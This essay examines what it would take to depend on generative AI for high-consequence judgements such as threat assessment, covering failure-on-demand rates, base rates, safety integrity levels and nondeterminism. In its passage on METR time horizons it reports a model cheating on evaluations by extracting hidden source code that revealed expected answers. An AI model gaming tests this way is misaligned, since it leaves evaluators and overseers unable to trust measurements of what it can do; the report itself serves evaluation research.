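# Generative AI for high-consequence judgements: what it would take to depend on it

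## What dependability means and how it differs from capability

People increasingly ask generative AI systems, which produce text, images or code on request, for judgements such as whether a message describes a real threat, which disease fits a set of symptoms, whether an old ruling governs a new case, or whether an odd reading at a plant points to a hazard. Most public discussion of these systems concerns their capability, meaning what a system can do on some of its attempts. Researchers usually report capability as an average score on a set of tasks. Dependability, an older idea from computer engineering, concerns whether people have good grounds for relying on a system's service. That depends on how often the system fails, how badly, and what anyone knows about its failures beforehand. The two properties often go together, but a system can have one without the other. Where one wrong answer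 can kill people or put an innocent person in prison, a high average score is a poor guide to whether a system is dependable.

### How a generative model reaches an answer

Most of these systems are large language models. Training adjusts billions of numerical weights until the model is good at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast body of writing. Further training makes it more likely to produce replies that people rate highly or that pass automatic checks. To write an answer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Suppose an analyst asks how likely a troop movement is to precede an attack, and after "The likelihood is" the model gives 55% to "low", 35% to "moderate" and 10% to "high". If the software draws at random in those proportions, about one run in ten will continue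 with "high". The paragraphs that follow will then probably support that answer, because every later token depends on the earlier ones.

Nothing in that loop checks whether a sentence is true. Search and document retrieval can supply evidence, and many recent models write out long chains of working before they answer, which helps on many tasks. But the working is randomly generated too. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) points out that its steps can be unsound, or can misdescribe how the model reached its answer, even when that answer is right. Engineers built older expert systems from explicit rules, which an inspector could at least read.

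Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence work in *AI and Expertise* as delegation. Decision-makers rely on a service to do some of the observing and interpreting that they cannot do first-hand. A judgement tool takes this delegation a step further. It is a generative AI system whose output is an assessment that a person or another system acts on. A chatbot becomes a judgement tool when an officer asks it whether a threat is credible and acts on the reply, but not when it only tidies the grammar of a threat report. The decision is high-consequence if a single error can cause death, conflict, loss of liberty or comparable harm.

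### Present use at the Pentagon and the CIA

The US Defense Department opened GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial AI models, to its personnel in December 2025. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reported 1.3 million users in May. At the end of August the department added ChatGPT and Grok to Google's Gemini. By then it counted 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million, according to Fortune (2026). An official quoted by Harper (2026) in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* said about half a million of those users turn to generative AI nearly every day. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reports a higher figure from the same days, which is hard to reconcile with the 1.7 million unless officials count users in different ways.

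None of these numbers counts threat assessments. The portal was set up for back-office work, among other tasks, and many of its users may never ask it for a judgement that matters. But the official in Harper's report said the department would also put the models on its secret and top-secret networks, which would bring them much closer to such judgements. At the same event, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said the spread of AI into everything scared him, mainly because computing capacity might run short.

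The CIA has gone further by using AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said on 9 April 2026, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says no human was involved, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, citing Politico, calls the report fully autonomous. Ellis also expects AI "coworkers" on analysts' screens. He said they "won't do the thinking for our analysts" but will help draft key judgements and compare drafts with the agency's standards. However, an analyst who starts from an AI draft of a key judgement has arguably already handed over some of the thinking. Defense One's account of the speech doesn't give the autonomous report's subject or mention any checks on it, so a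 reader can't tell whether it was a routine digest or a warning that somebody acted on.

### The classical definition

Engineers settled most of the vocabulary for this problem well before language models existed. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines dependability as "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". It also gives a test, which is that a system's failures must be neither more frequent nor more severe than is acceptable. Justifying trust takes evidence, and if all we know about a tool is that it has not failed yet, that may only be luck. Applying the test also requires someone to decide how many failures of each kind the use can tolerate. A benchmark score can't establish that trust is justified or how many failures are acceptable.

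Dependability covers several attributes that people often treat as one. Reliability is the probability that a system performs as required, without failure, over a stated amount of use under stated conditions. Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for the users and their surroundings. Security is protection against people who want to corrupt the system, block it or steal from it. Avižienis and colleagues define it as a combination of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and treat it as a separate concept that overlaps heavily with dependability. The distinction has little practical use for a judgement tool, because an adversary who can alter an assessment ruins it as thoroughly as a bug does, so "dependability" here includes security.

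A warning tool that raises a false alarm every morning is unreliable, but it may be safe if the duty officer can dismiss each alarm in a minute and keeps reading them. A tool that errs once in ten thousand reports is very reliable, but it is unsafe if that one error is a false warning of a missile launch and nobody reviews it before the response. Either tool would be insecure if an outsider could plant text in the reports it reads. Avižienis and colleagues call a failure catastrophic when the harm is orders of magnitude greater than the benefit of correct service. High-consequence judgements can fail in this way, because no number of correct routine assessments makes up for one that starts a war.

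### Failure on demand

To put a number on reliability an assessor has to say what is being counted. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, carries the standard terms over from older software. A demand is one occasion on which somebody asks the tool for a judgement. The operational profile is the mix of demands and conditions in real use, with their frequencies. The oracle is the procedure that decides whether a given output was a failure. Together they yield the probability of failure on demand, or PFD, the chance that the tool fails on a demand drawn from the operational profile:

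PFD = Σ p(x) · F(x)

The sum runs over every kind of demand x. Here p(x) is the share of all demands that are of kind x, and F(x) is 1 if the tool fails on that kind and 0 if it does not. (The industrial safety standard IEC 61508, from which Zhao takes the term, counts only dangerous failures.)

In security work, an opponent partly determines a tool's operational profile, the mix of cases it meets in use, and so affects its probability of failure on demand (PFD). Suppose a tool assesses incident reports and fails on every deliberate deception but on nothing else. In quiet times, 90% of the reports are clear, 9% conflict with one another and 1% are deceptions, so the PFD is 0.90 × 0 + 0.09 × 0 + 0.01 × 1, or 1%. If the opponent feeds false reports into the system during a crisis and deceptions rise to 20% of the total, the PFD rises to 20%, even though the tool has not changed.

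A generative model can answer the same report correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so F(x) need not be 0 or 1. F(x) then becomes the fraction of runs that fail. If the tool also fails on half its runs over conflicting reports, the quiet-time PFD becomes 0.09 × 0.5 + 0.01, or 5.5%. A PFD covers only the next demand. A tool with a PFD of 1% has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of handling 100 demands without a failure if its failures are independent, which they may well not be.

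Zhao uses an old study of nine large IBM software products to show how much the profile matters. About a third of the faults in those products would each cause trouble only about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that strikes every five years prevents 0.2. An error count is therefore very little use for judging reliability without the frequency of each error in use. Many benchmarks produce something close to such a count, because their designers pick hard or unusual tasks to expose weaknesses. Zhao accepts that a benchmark can support a reliability claim, but only if someone shows how its tasks relate to a particular user's demands.

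It is hard to find an oracle, a way to tell whether an output is correct, for judgement tools. An auditor can check the sums in a payroll program. But if a tool calls an attack unlikely and no attack comes, the judgement may still have been careless and right by luck. Some assessments are never shown to be right or wrong. Avižienis and colleagues made the more general point that people can dispute whether a failure has occurred, and that an output can meet its written specification and still be a failure because the specification was wrong.

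There is disagreement about what should count as success or failure. The PFD formula is usually applied to outcomes alone. Pan and colleagues want the reasoning to count as well, so that a right answer reached by invalid working is a failure, and a tool succeeds if it detects that its evidence is too thin and passes the case to a person. Treating such a referral as a success seems plainly right for high-consequence work, so long as there is a person to take the case. Treating invalid working as a failure is harder than it may appear, because the oracle must then grade the working, which, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge, may not be a faithful record of how the model reached its answer. But an assessor who ignores bad working loses an early warning, since a tool that was right by accident will probably be wrong on a similar case later.

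### Two tools

In an invented example, a desk receives 1,000 incident reports a month and must judge which of them describe an attack in preparation. Tool A judges 950 correctly. Its 50 errors have no common feature that anyone has found, and in five of them it dismisses a real attack. Tool B judges 880 correctly, but all 120 of its errors are among the 150 reports that rest on a single translated source, and a clerk can identify those reports before they go to B.

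A scores higher than B on a leaderboard, 95% to 88%. Suppose the desk has analysts who can handle 150 reports a month and get 4% of them wrong. If the desk uses B, it sends them the single-source reports. If it uses A, it doesn't know where the errors are, so it can do no better than send them 150 reports at random.

| Arrangement | Expected errors per 1,000 reports |
|---|---|
| Tool A alone | 50 |
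| Tool B alone | 120 |
| Tool A, with 150 random reports to analysts | 48.5 |
| Tool B, with its 150 single-source reports to analysts | 6 |

The same human effort removes nearly all of B's errors but few of A's. If one analyst error in ten is grave, the desk can expect a grave error about every seven weeks with B and more than one a week with A.

B's advantage depends on how well the clerk, the analysts and B itself perform. If the clerk misses one in ten single-source reports, B will judge those reports and get 80% of them wrong. The total then rises from 6 errors to about 17, still far below A's. B keeps its advantage until the clerk misses well over a third of the single-source reports. If these reports are hard for people too, and the analysts get a third of them wrong, that alone produces 50 errors and eliminates the advantage. B also loses its advantage if it gets 5% of the other 850,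 supposedly clean, reports wrong, and ruling that out requires testing B on many of them.

The condition most likely to fail in a crisis is analyst capacity. Suppose single-source reports rise from 150 to 400 a month while the analysts can still take only 150. If the other 250 go to B because nobody else can take them, B gets about 200 of them wrong, and the desk would have done much better with A. A is also better for a desk that has no analysts, or too little time to use them, because the comparison then returns to 50 errors for A against 120 for B. For low-stakes sorting, such as choosing which reports to read first when staff will read them all by evening, A is the better choice because its average accuracy is higher.

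So the 88% tool is the one to depend on when somebody can recognise its bad cases in advance, and another route handles those cases better and has capacity for them. Avižienis and colleagues call a system fail-controlled if its failures stay within specified kinds and an acceptable extent. B comes close to that only with its clerk and analysts. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) go further in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. Classical assurance requires a near-complete understanding of any critical component, which they consider infeasible for AI, so they would place as little trust as possible in the AI part and surround it with simpler systems that guard it.

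An advocate of A could fairly argue that its errors seem unpredictable partly because we do not yet understand them. Zhao makes a similar point about conventional software, where failures look random partly because the assessor does not know which inputs trigger them. With more study, A's 50 errors might prove to share a feature, or A might learn to report low confidence on just those cases. The desk could then route those cases, and A would be clearly better. That is a good reason to keep studying A, but until the study succeeds, the desk has to plan around the errors as they stand.

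### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

The 50% time horizon, developed by the non-profit AI evaluator METR, is probably the best-known measure of AI capability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced it as the time humans typically take over tasks that a model completes half the time. Evaluators time skilled people on each task and run the model on it about eight times. They then fit a logistic (S-shaped) curve that gives the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. The 50% horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. METR's running tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, also plots the length at which it is 80%.

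On METR's original task suite, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The model can take on tasks that amount to half a day's work, but it fails about half of them. For it to fail only one in five, the tasks must be about eleven times shorter. A newspaper that prints only the longer figure gives readers the picture of an assistant that can do half a day's work, without telling them how often it fails.

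The two points determine the curve, and extending it gives a horizon of about 7 minutes at 90% success and about 7 seconds at 99%. METR did not publish those figures, and they are not reliable, because this far from the two points they depend almost entirely on the shape of the formula rather than on the data. They do give a sense of how much shorter the horizon would be at the success rates a high-consequence use would require. The horizon is also measured on software and research tasks with checkable answers, which do not match the operational profile of threat assessment, and it treats all failures as equally bad.

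Those figures are from 2025, and the models have improved a lot since. METR's latest update, from November 2026, is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report in The Information and writes that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, he writes, but they still fall short of people on open-ended work that calls for judgement. This account is second-hand, so it deserves some caution, but it suggests that the gains are greatest where a checkable answer exists.

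METR had already found time horizons difficult to measure. In January, it reported in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that even the revised suite had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. In June, it faced an oracle problem when it tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same software set-up, for instance by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In a post that OpenAI reviewed and approved, METR (2026) reported that the model's measured horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators detected and treated the runs in which it cheated.

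In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's own data to argue that the length of real research tasks its systems complete at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. Naam is a commentator arguing for a position, and the data cover only a few months at one company, but his explanation for the gap is plausible. Benchmark tasks have to be scored mechanically as successes or failures, so they tend to be tidier than office work.

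Some newer scores do count repeated attempts. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra, launched in November 2026, answered 62.5% of the questions in a test of financial and data analysis correctly on all five independent attempts. The model's ordinary average could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it never gets the remaining questions right, to 92.5%, if it gets each of them right four times out of five. At the lower end, the model always fails the same questions, and somebody might learn to recognise these and send them elsewhere, as with tool B. At the upper end, it has a one-in-five chance of error on each of more than a third of the questions, and a user who asks only once cannot see this. Researchers at Princeton have measured this kind of inconsistency separately from accuracy.

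## Setting the requirement: which failures matter and how often they may happen

Whether 62.5% on that test is good enough depends on how the answers will be used. It may be enough for a first draft of a budget that an accountant will check line by line, but it would be far too low for deciding whether to evacuate an embassy. A tool can only be dependable for a particular use, so somebody has to state that use before anyone can test the tool for it.

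Aviation already works this way. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers but never software on its own, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*. They also write that no modern aircraft has had an accident because engineers failed to meet the safety requirements, and that the fault has always been in requirements that did not deal with some hazard. Their worst example is the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where nobody had properly dealt with the chance that one faulty sensor would send wrong readings to the flight-control software.

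A company that trains a general-purpose model can't set the requirement for its customers because it doesn't know how they will use the model, so the agency that deploys it has to. A former chief AI officer of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency makes a similar argument in The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*. He wants the Pentagon to accredit models for specific uses and stop seeking a blanket approval for all of government.

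### From a decision to a tolerable rate

A hypothetical watch desk receives 12,000 reports a year about possible attacks on a dozen embassies, and about four of them concern a real attack. A judgement tool marks each report "act" or "file", and the desk begins by writing down which decision each mark informs. If analysts read every report by evening and the tool only sets the order, a wrong "file" delays their reading of that report by a few hours. If they work on the "act" pile and only skim the rest, the same error can lead to deaths.

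The desk then lists the ways an output can be wrong, ranks them by consequence, and decides how often it could tolerate each one.

| Error | Likely consequence | Tolerable rate for the whole desk |
|---|---|---|
| The desk files a report of a real attack | Deaths without warning | Once in 100 years |
| Guards act on a harmless report | Armed confrontation with innocent people | Once in 50 years |
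| The warning is right but names the wrong embassy | Guards in the wrong place | Once in 50 years |
| A cited source does not support the claim | An analyst loses an hour | Once a month |
| No answer arrives in time | An analyst reads the report unaided | Ten times a week |

In *System Reliability Theory*, Rausand divides such a requirement into what the function must do and how likely it must be to do it. Most of the argument will be about the second part, and no formula settles it. Bloomfield and Rushby call tolerable risk a social and political question that depends on who bears the risk and who benefits. In the table, whoever signs off the requirement is choosing between embassy staff, who bear the risk in the first row, and people who live nearby, who bear most of the risk in the second and have no say.

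The rates also have to hold in the worst conditions that the desk is meant to handle. When an aircraft is meant to fly in a particular condition, such as very low visibility, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) advises assessors, in most cases, to set the probability of encountering that condition at 1. They usually can't lower their estimate of the risk on the grounds that most days are clear. The equivalent for a watch desk is to assume that an opponent is already planting reports, however well the tool does in quiet months.

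Finally, the requirement has to state when nobody may use the tool. A rule like "do not use it on difficult cases" is useless, because somebody would have to judge the case to apply it. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how operators keep a nuclear reactor within safe limits by watching a few outside measurements, such as temperature, pressure and flow, without modelling everything in the core. A desk can do something similar with facts that a clerk can check: the testers covered the report's language, the report rests on at least two sources, the newest source is less than a day old, and fewer than 50 reports are waiting for an analyst. If any of these conditions fails, the report goes to a person. The desk should decide before a crisis what to do if no person is free.

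### Ten threats in a million people

A requirement that sounds strict can be almost worthless when the tool is looking for something with a low base rate (the share of all cases examined in which it occurs). Suppose a tool screens a million people, 10 of whom are real threats, and it is right about 99% of the threats and 99% of the non-threats. On average, it flags 9.9 of the threats and about 10,000 of the other people, so only about one in 1,000 of the people it flags is a real threat.

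The general formula is:

chance that a flagged person is a threat = b·s / (b·s + (1 − b)·f)

Here b is the base rate, s is the share of threats the tool flags, and f is the share of non-threats it flags.

| Right on threats | Right on non-threats | People flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | about 10,010 | 1 in 1,011 |
| 99% | 99.9% | about 1,010 | 1 in 102 |
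| 99% | 99.999% | about 20 | 1 in 2 |

Making the tool perfect at detecting threats would catch, on average, only a tenth of a person more. Nearly all the room for improvement is in reducing false alarms. Even if the tool correctly cleared 99.9% of innocent people, about a hundred would still come under suspicion for every real threat. Overall accuracy is no guide here, because a tool that clears everybody is right 99.999% of the time and catches no one.

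Whether a one in 1,011 chance that a flag is real is good enough to act on depends on the action. If missing a threat costs M, a false alarm costs A, and following up a threat reliably stops it, a flag is worth following up when the chance that it is real exceeds A / (A + M). Suppose a miss costs $10 million in harm. If the follow-up is a records check that costs $2,000, the threshold is 1 in 5,001, and flags from even the 99% tool easily exceed it. If the follow-up is a week's detention, which the agency values at $200,000, the threshold is 1 in 51, and neither the 99% nor the 99.9% tool meets it. An agency could reasonably use the 99% tool to order records checks but forbid detaining anyone on the basis of its flags alone.

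Costs also determine where to set the cut-off on a tool that produces a score. Suppose a lenient cut-off catches 99% of threats and is right on 99% of non-threats, as in the example above, while a strict one catches only 90% of threats but is right on 99.9% of non-threats. If a records check costs $2,000 and a missed threat costs $10 million, the lenient setting costs $21 million on average, nearly all of it for false alarms. The strict setting costs $12 million, although it misses ten times as many threats. The lenient setting is better only if a miss costs more than $20 million.

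Every cut-off implies some ratio between the two costs, even if nobody has written it down, though many people dislike putting a price on a death. The figures here are invented, and the sums assume that investigators can check 10,000 people as carefully as 1,000. If they can't, the lenient setting may catch fewer threats in practice, even though it catches more in these sums.

### The bands that engineers use

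Engineers who build emergency shutdown systems have standard bands for how often a safety function may fail. The industrial standard IEC 61508 calls these bands safety integrity levels, or SILs. The instrument makers PR electronics and Pepperl+Fuchs both publish them, with one scale for functions called on at most once a year and another for functions called on more often.

| Level | Chance of dangerous failure per demand (at most one demand a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (more than one demand a year) |
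|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | one in 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | one in 1 million to 10 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | one in 10 million to 100 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | one in 100 million to 1 billion hours |

The strictest figures match the lowest failure rates that designers may claim for any single system under the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010). The IEC set these limits because it considered them the best that fairly complex systems could achieve at the time.

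A judgement tool in frequent use belongs on the per-hour scale. The embassy desk's limit of one missed attack in 100 years is one in 876,000 hours, which falls within SIL 1, the weakest level. Tool A, the 95% tool that dismissed five real attacks a month, fails dangerously about once every 146 hours, nearly 700 times as often as SIL 1 allows.

There are reasons not to apply the bands too literally. The IEC leaves each industry to decide which level a particular use needs. It wrote the standard for systems that carry out a specified safety function, so a tool that only advises an analyst may fall outside it altogether. A person can be part of such a system, but the standard does not cover human factors in detail. Even so, a buyer who is told that a tool is "safety-grade" can ask the seller which row of the table that means.

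Aviation's best-known target is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. The FAA applies it to each failure condition separately, though people often take it to cover the whole aircraft. The number goes back to British regulators working on Concorde in the 1960s. They put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which gave a limit of one in 10 million hours for all such failures together. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them, which gave one in a billion hours for each. Although the target rests on a rough estimate and a guess at the number of failure conditions, the FAA has kept it because aircraft designed under it have proved acceptably safe in service.

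Less severe failures may happen more often. The FAA allows a hazardous failure, which might kill or badly injure a few people, about once in 10 million hours, and a major one, which might cause some injuries, about once in 100,000. Meeting these figures is not enough. If experience shows that a failure thought nearly impossible can happen, a calculated probability below one in a billion does not make the design acceptable. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may lead to catastrophe, however improbable the designer thinks it is.

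That last rule would probably help the embassy desk more than any of the numbers. A desk that adopts it has to arrange its work so that no wrong output can by itself send armed guards into a building. The desk can check this by reading its own procedures, without estimating anything.

### The share left to the model

The rates in the desk's table apply to the whole arrangement, including translators, document search, the model, analysts and the telephone line to the embassy, so the model may account for only part of the failures allowed. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* gives the basic conversion as h/d, the tolerable rate of the harmful event divided by the rate of demands. Omron gives it for functions with infrequent demands, but it works as a first approximation here. The desk tolerates 0.01 missed attacks a year and receives four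 reports of real attacks a year, so the arrangement as a whole may mishandle 0.0025 of those reports, or 1 in 400.

Now suppose an analyst skims everything the tool files and catches nine in ten of its mistakes. The steps before the analyst, including the model, may then together fail on 1 report in 40, or 2.5%. Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure [h-1] (PFH)* explains that engineers add the failure rates of the parts along a chain, and the same approximation works for small probabilities. If translation ruins 1% of reports and the search misses the vital document in another 1%, the model may fail on at most 0.5%, or 1 in 200.

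If the analyst is tired and catches only half the mistakes, the allowance for everything before the analyst falls from 2.5% to 0.5%. Translation and search already use four times that much, so even a perfect model could not meet the requirement, and the desk would do better to spend its money on translators.

The calculation assumes that the analyst is no worse at catching the tool's mistakes than at catching other people's. An analyst who reads the same bad translation as the tool will tend to miss the same attack, and the nine-in-ten figure is then too high. A trustworthy figure for the analyst is also hard to find. The FAA lets designers take credit for a crew's response if it demands no exceptional skill, but does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew error. Bloomfield and Rushby add that failures in running the service, such as a bad software update, also use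 up some of the allowance.

### When the truth arrives late or never

All of this assumes an oracle, meaning a reliable source of correct answers, which many intelligence estimates lack. An estimate of a foreign leader's intentions, for example, may be impossible to check because he may change his mind, die, or lie about them in his memoirs. Agencies grade such estimates in other ways, each of which misses something important.

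One way to test a tool is to ask a panel of experts and count agreement with them as success. A panel can mark answers to any question, including questions about motives, within days. But it shares the blind spots of its profession. In October 2002, most US intelligence agencies agreed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion. A panel that shared the agencies' view would have marked a tool wrong for correctly disagreeing.

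Panels also make ordinary mistakes, and when a tool rarely fails, these can outnumber its real failures. Suppose a tool fails on 1 output in 400. If the panel catches 90% of its failures but wrongly rejects 2% of its good outputs, the measured failure rate is 2.2%, nearly nine times the true figure. Even for a perfect tool, the panel would measure a failure rate of 2%. Zhao warns that errors in judging can make a reliability estimate look more precise than it is. A desk that requires a failure rate of 1 in 400 can't use this panel to verify that a tool meets it.

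Forecasts avoid the circularity because they can be checked against events. An assessor can ask the tool for probabilities on questions with a deadline, such as whether a ceasefire will hold until June, and score the answers with a rule that rewards honest probabilities. But a tool that does well on such questions may still misjudge a leader's intentions. Acting on a warning can also make it look wrong. If the tool warns of an attack on an embassy, and the attackers stay away because the embassy doubled its guards, the warning counts as a false alarm.

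We can learn very little about the quality of a judgement from a single outcome. In 2011 US officials put the chance that Osama bin Laden was in the compound at Abbottabad at anything from about 40% to 95%. He was there, so the 95% estimate scores best, but that is weak evidence that whoever gave it had assessed the intelligence best. Finding out who judges best takes many comparable forecasts, and there are few decisions of that kind.

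A third approach is to assess how the analysis was done, whatever the outcome. US intelligence agencies have had a standard for this since 2007, Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Director of National Intelligence rewrote in 2015. Among other things, analysts must describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumption, consider alternatives and use fixed terms for likelihood, such as "likely" for 55% to 80%. A reviewer can check all of this on the day of writing. Analysts should also make accurate judgements, but the directive acknowledges that accuracy can be hard to establish and that reviewers can only assess it afterwards.

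An estimate can meet every procedural test in the directive and still be wrong. This is a bigger problem with a language model than with an analyst. Convincing alternatives and caveats are some evidence that a human writer has thought about them, because they take effort to write. A model can produce them in seconds for any conclusion. If the CIA's AI "coworkers" check drafts that AI also wrote, high marks might show only that both systems had learned the house style.

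The most practical response may be to require less of the tool. If a desk can't check that no more than 1 estimate in 400 is wrong, it can still use the documents it already holds to check whether every cited report supports the sentence that cites it, and whether the tool mentioned the three reports that contradict its conclusion. The desk can then use the tool to assemble the evidence and leave the conclusion to an analyst. The analyst may be no more accurate than the tool, but the desk avoids relying on a failure rate that nobody has been able to measure.

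### Perfect, as good as people, or better than nothing

People who agree on all of this can still disagree about how strict the requirement should be. The Cipher Brief article comes nearest to demanding perfection when it calls "good enough" a liability in national security. That is persuasive for some decisions. Nobody would formally accept one mistaken nuclear launch per century, and if a regulator tolerates a small number of catastrophes, designers may treat that number as a quota.

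But testing cannot show that a tool never fails, and one kind of error can be eliminated by accepting another. A tool that flags everyone misses no threats, but it also flags harmless people. The writer asks for statistical scores and approval for particular missions, which amounts to a threshold for acceptable failure. He wants no threshold for nuclear launch, because he would never give an AI control of the weapons. If no failure rate is tolerable, it seems right for the requirement to forbid the use or make sure that no single output can cause the harm.

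Others would compare the tool with the people who do the job now. *Measuring Reliability*, a training card produced with the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, states that AI systems must perform at least as reliably as the people or systems they replace. The best argument for this standard is fairness, because it is odd to reject a tool for an error rate that we accept from a doctor. Singh, Meyer and Thomas (2014), in *The frequency of diagnostic errors in outpatient care*, estimated that about 5% of US adults experience a diagnostic error in outpatient care each year.

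But "as reliably" may refer to an average over very different errors. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, Ulery and colleagues (2011) gave 169 examiners pairs of prints, knowing which pairs matched. The examiners declared a false match on 0.1% of the non-matching pairs and wrongly excluded 7.5% of the matching ones. On equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs, a tool that erred 1% of the time on each would make about a quarter as many mistakes as the examiners, but ten times as many false matches, which can send an innocent person to prison. The comparison therefore has to be made separately for each row of a table like the embassy desk's.

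For threat assessment, there is often no measure of human accuracy to compare an AI system with. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) comes closest to providing one, scoring 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts did very well and erred mainly by being underconfident. That is a harder benchmark than many advocates of AI might expect, though it covers only analysts in one country and forecasts whose outcomes the researchers could establish.

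The remaining position is that a tool should go into use as soon as it reduces total harm. Kalra and Groves (2017) argued this for self-driving cars in *The Enemy of Good*. In most of their scenarios, allowing the cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers saves more lives than waiting until they are nearly perfect. The same argument could apply to an overloaded desk. If its analysts can read only half of the 12,000 reports, chosen at random, they will miss, on average, two of the four that concern a real attack. A tool that wrongly files one attack report in 20 would be a great improvement, even though it falls far short of 1 in 400.

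I find no good answer to that argument where the alternative really is an unread pile.

It is weaker elsewhere, partly because watch desks get less feedback than carmakers. Crashes are visible, so a manufacturer can count them and improve the car, and the later gains in safety make up for the harm done by early use. A desk may never discover which filed reports were real, in which case it learns very little from early use. Agencies also tend to screen more people when screening is cheap. An agency that once checked 10,000 people may decide to check a million, and false alarms then fall on people who were never at risk of suspicion before.

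The public may not accept the bare arithmetic either. Bloomfield and Rushby report a judgement that people's tolerance for deaths caused by autonomous vehicles is 100 times lower than for deaths caused by human drivers. Some of that difference may be prejudice against machines, but some of it is reasonable. Different analysts tend to make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model can all make the same mistake at once, and an opponent who finds it can exploit it repeatedly.

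*Measuring Reliability* combines two of these positions, which seems sensible. It sets the threshold for each error based on its consequences, and requires the tool to perform at least as well as people do now. If the tool can't yet meet its threshold, an overloaded desk could still use it to choose which unread reports an analyst opens next, as long as nobody treats the remaining reports as cleared.

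## Giving the same judgement on the same evidence

A tool can meet its required failure rate and still give different answers to identical reports. Suppose two liaison officers send the embassy desk identical copies of an informant's warning, and the tool marks one "act" and the other "file". One of those judgements must be wrong, and nothing in the evidence explains the difference. A judgement tool should give the same answer when someone runs it again (consistency), when only the wording or layout of a case changes (robustness), and when the person asking has let slip which answer they want.

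### Why a second run can differ

Much of the variation is deliberate, because the software draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In the earlier example, the model gave 55% to "low", 35% to "moderate" and 10% to "high". A temperature of 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 squares them before rescaling, which gives "low" about 70%, "moderate" 28% and "high" 2%. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token.

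A language model's answers often vary even at a temperature of zero, which ought to produce the same answer every time. This happens because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change the total. For example, if a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and stores 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and stores 1,010. A language model does a vast number of such sums for every token, and the chip divides them up in whatever way is fastest, which on a shared server can depend on how many other people's requests are in the same batch. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists batch size and the way the chip schedules its calculations among the causes of variation at temperature zero.

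These differences are tiny and usually harmless. But they can change which token the model picks when two are almost tied, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that choice. A long chain of reasoning has many points where this can happen.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab put one question to a model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. After they rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of the sums, all 1,000 answers were identical. The rewritten calculations were slower. In a separate test, the faster version of them took 42 seconds to do a job that normally took 26.

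An agency that runs a model on its own servers can accept that trade-off. One that rents a commercial model usually can't, because the provider controls the servers. Rabanser and colleagues tested reasoning models, which write out their working before answering, and found that the providers didn't even let users set the temperature.

Repeatable answers are useful in an inquiry because an investigator can replay a case and examine the information the tool was given. But a repeatable answer can still be wrong, and forcing a tool to give the same answer every time can hide its uncertainty. For example, two tools might each get 1 report in 100 wrong, where one always fails on the same 1% of reports, while the other is always right on 98% and has an even chance of being right each time on the remaining 2%.

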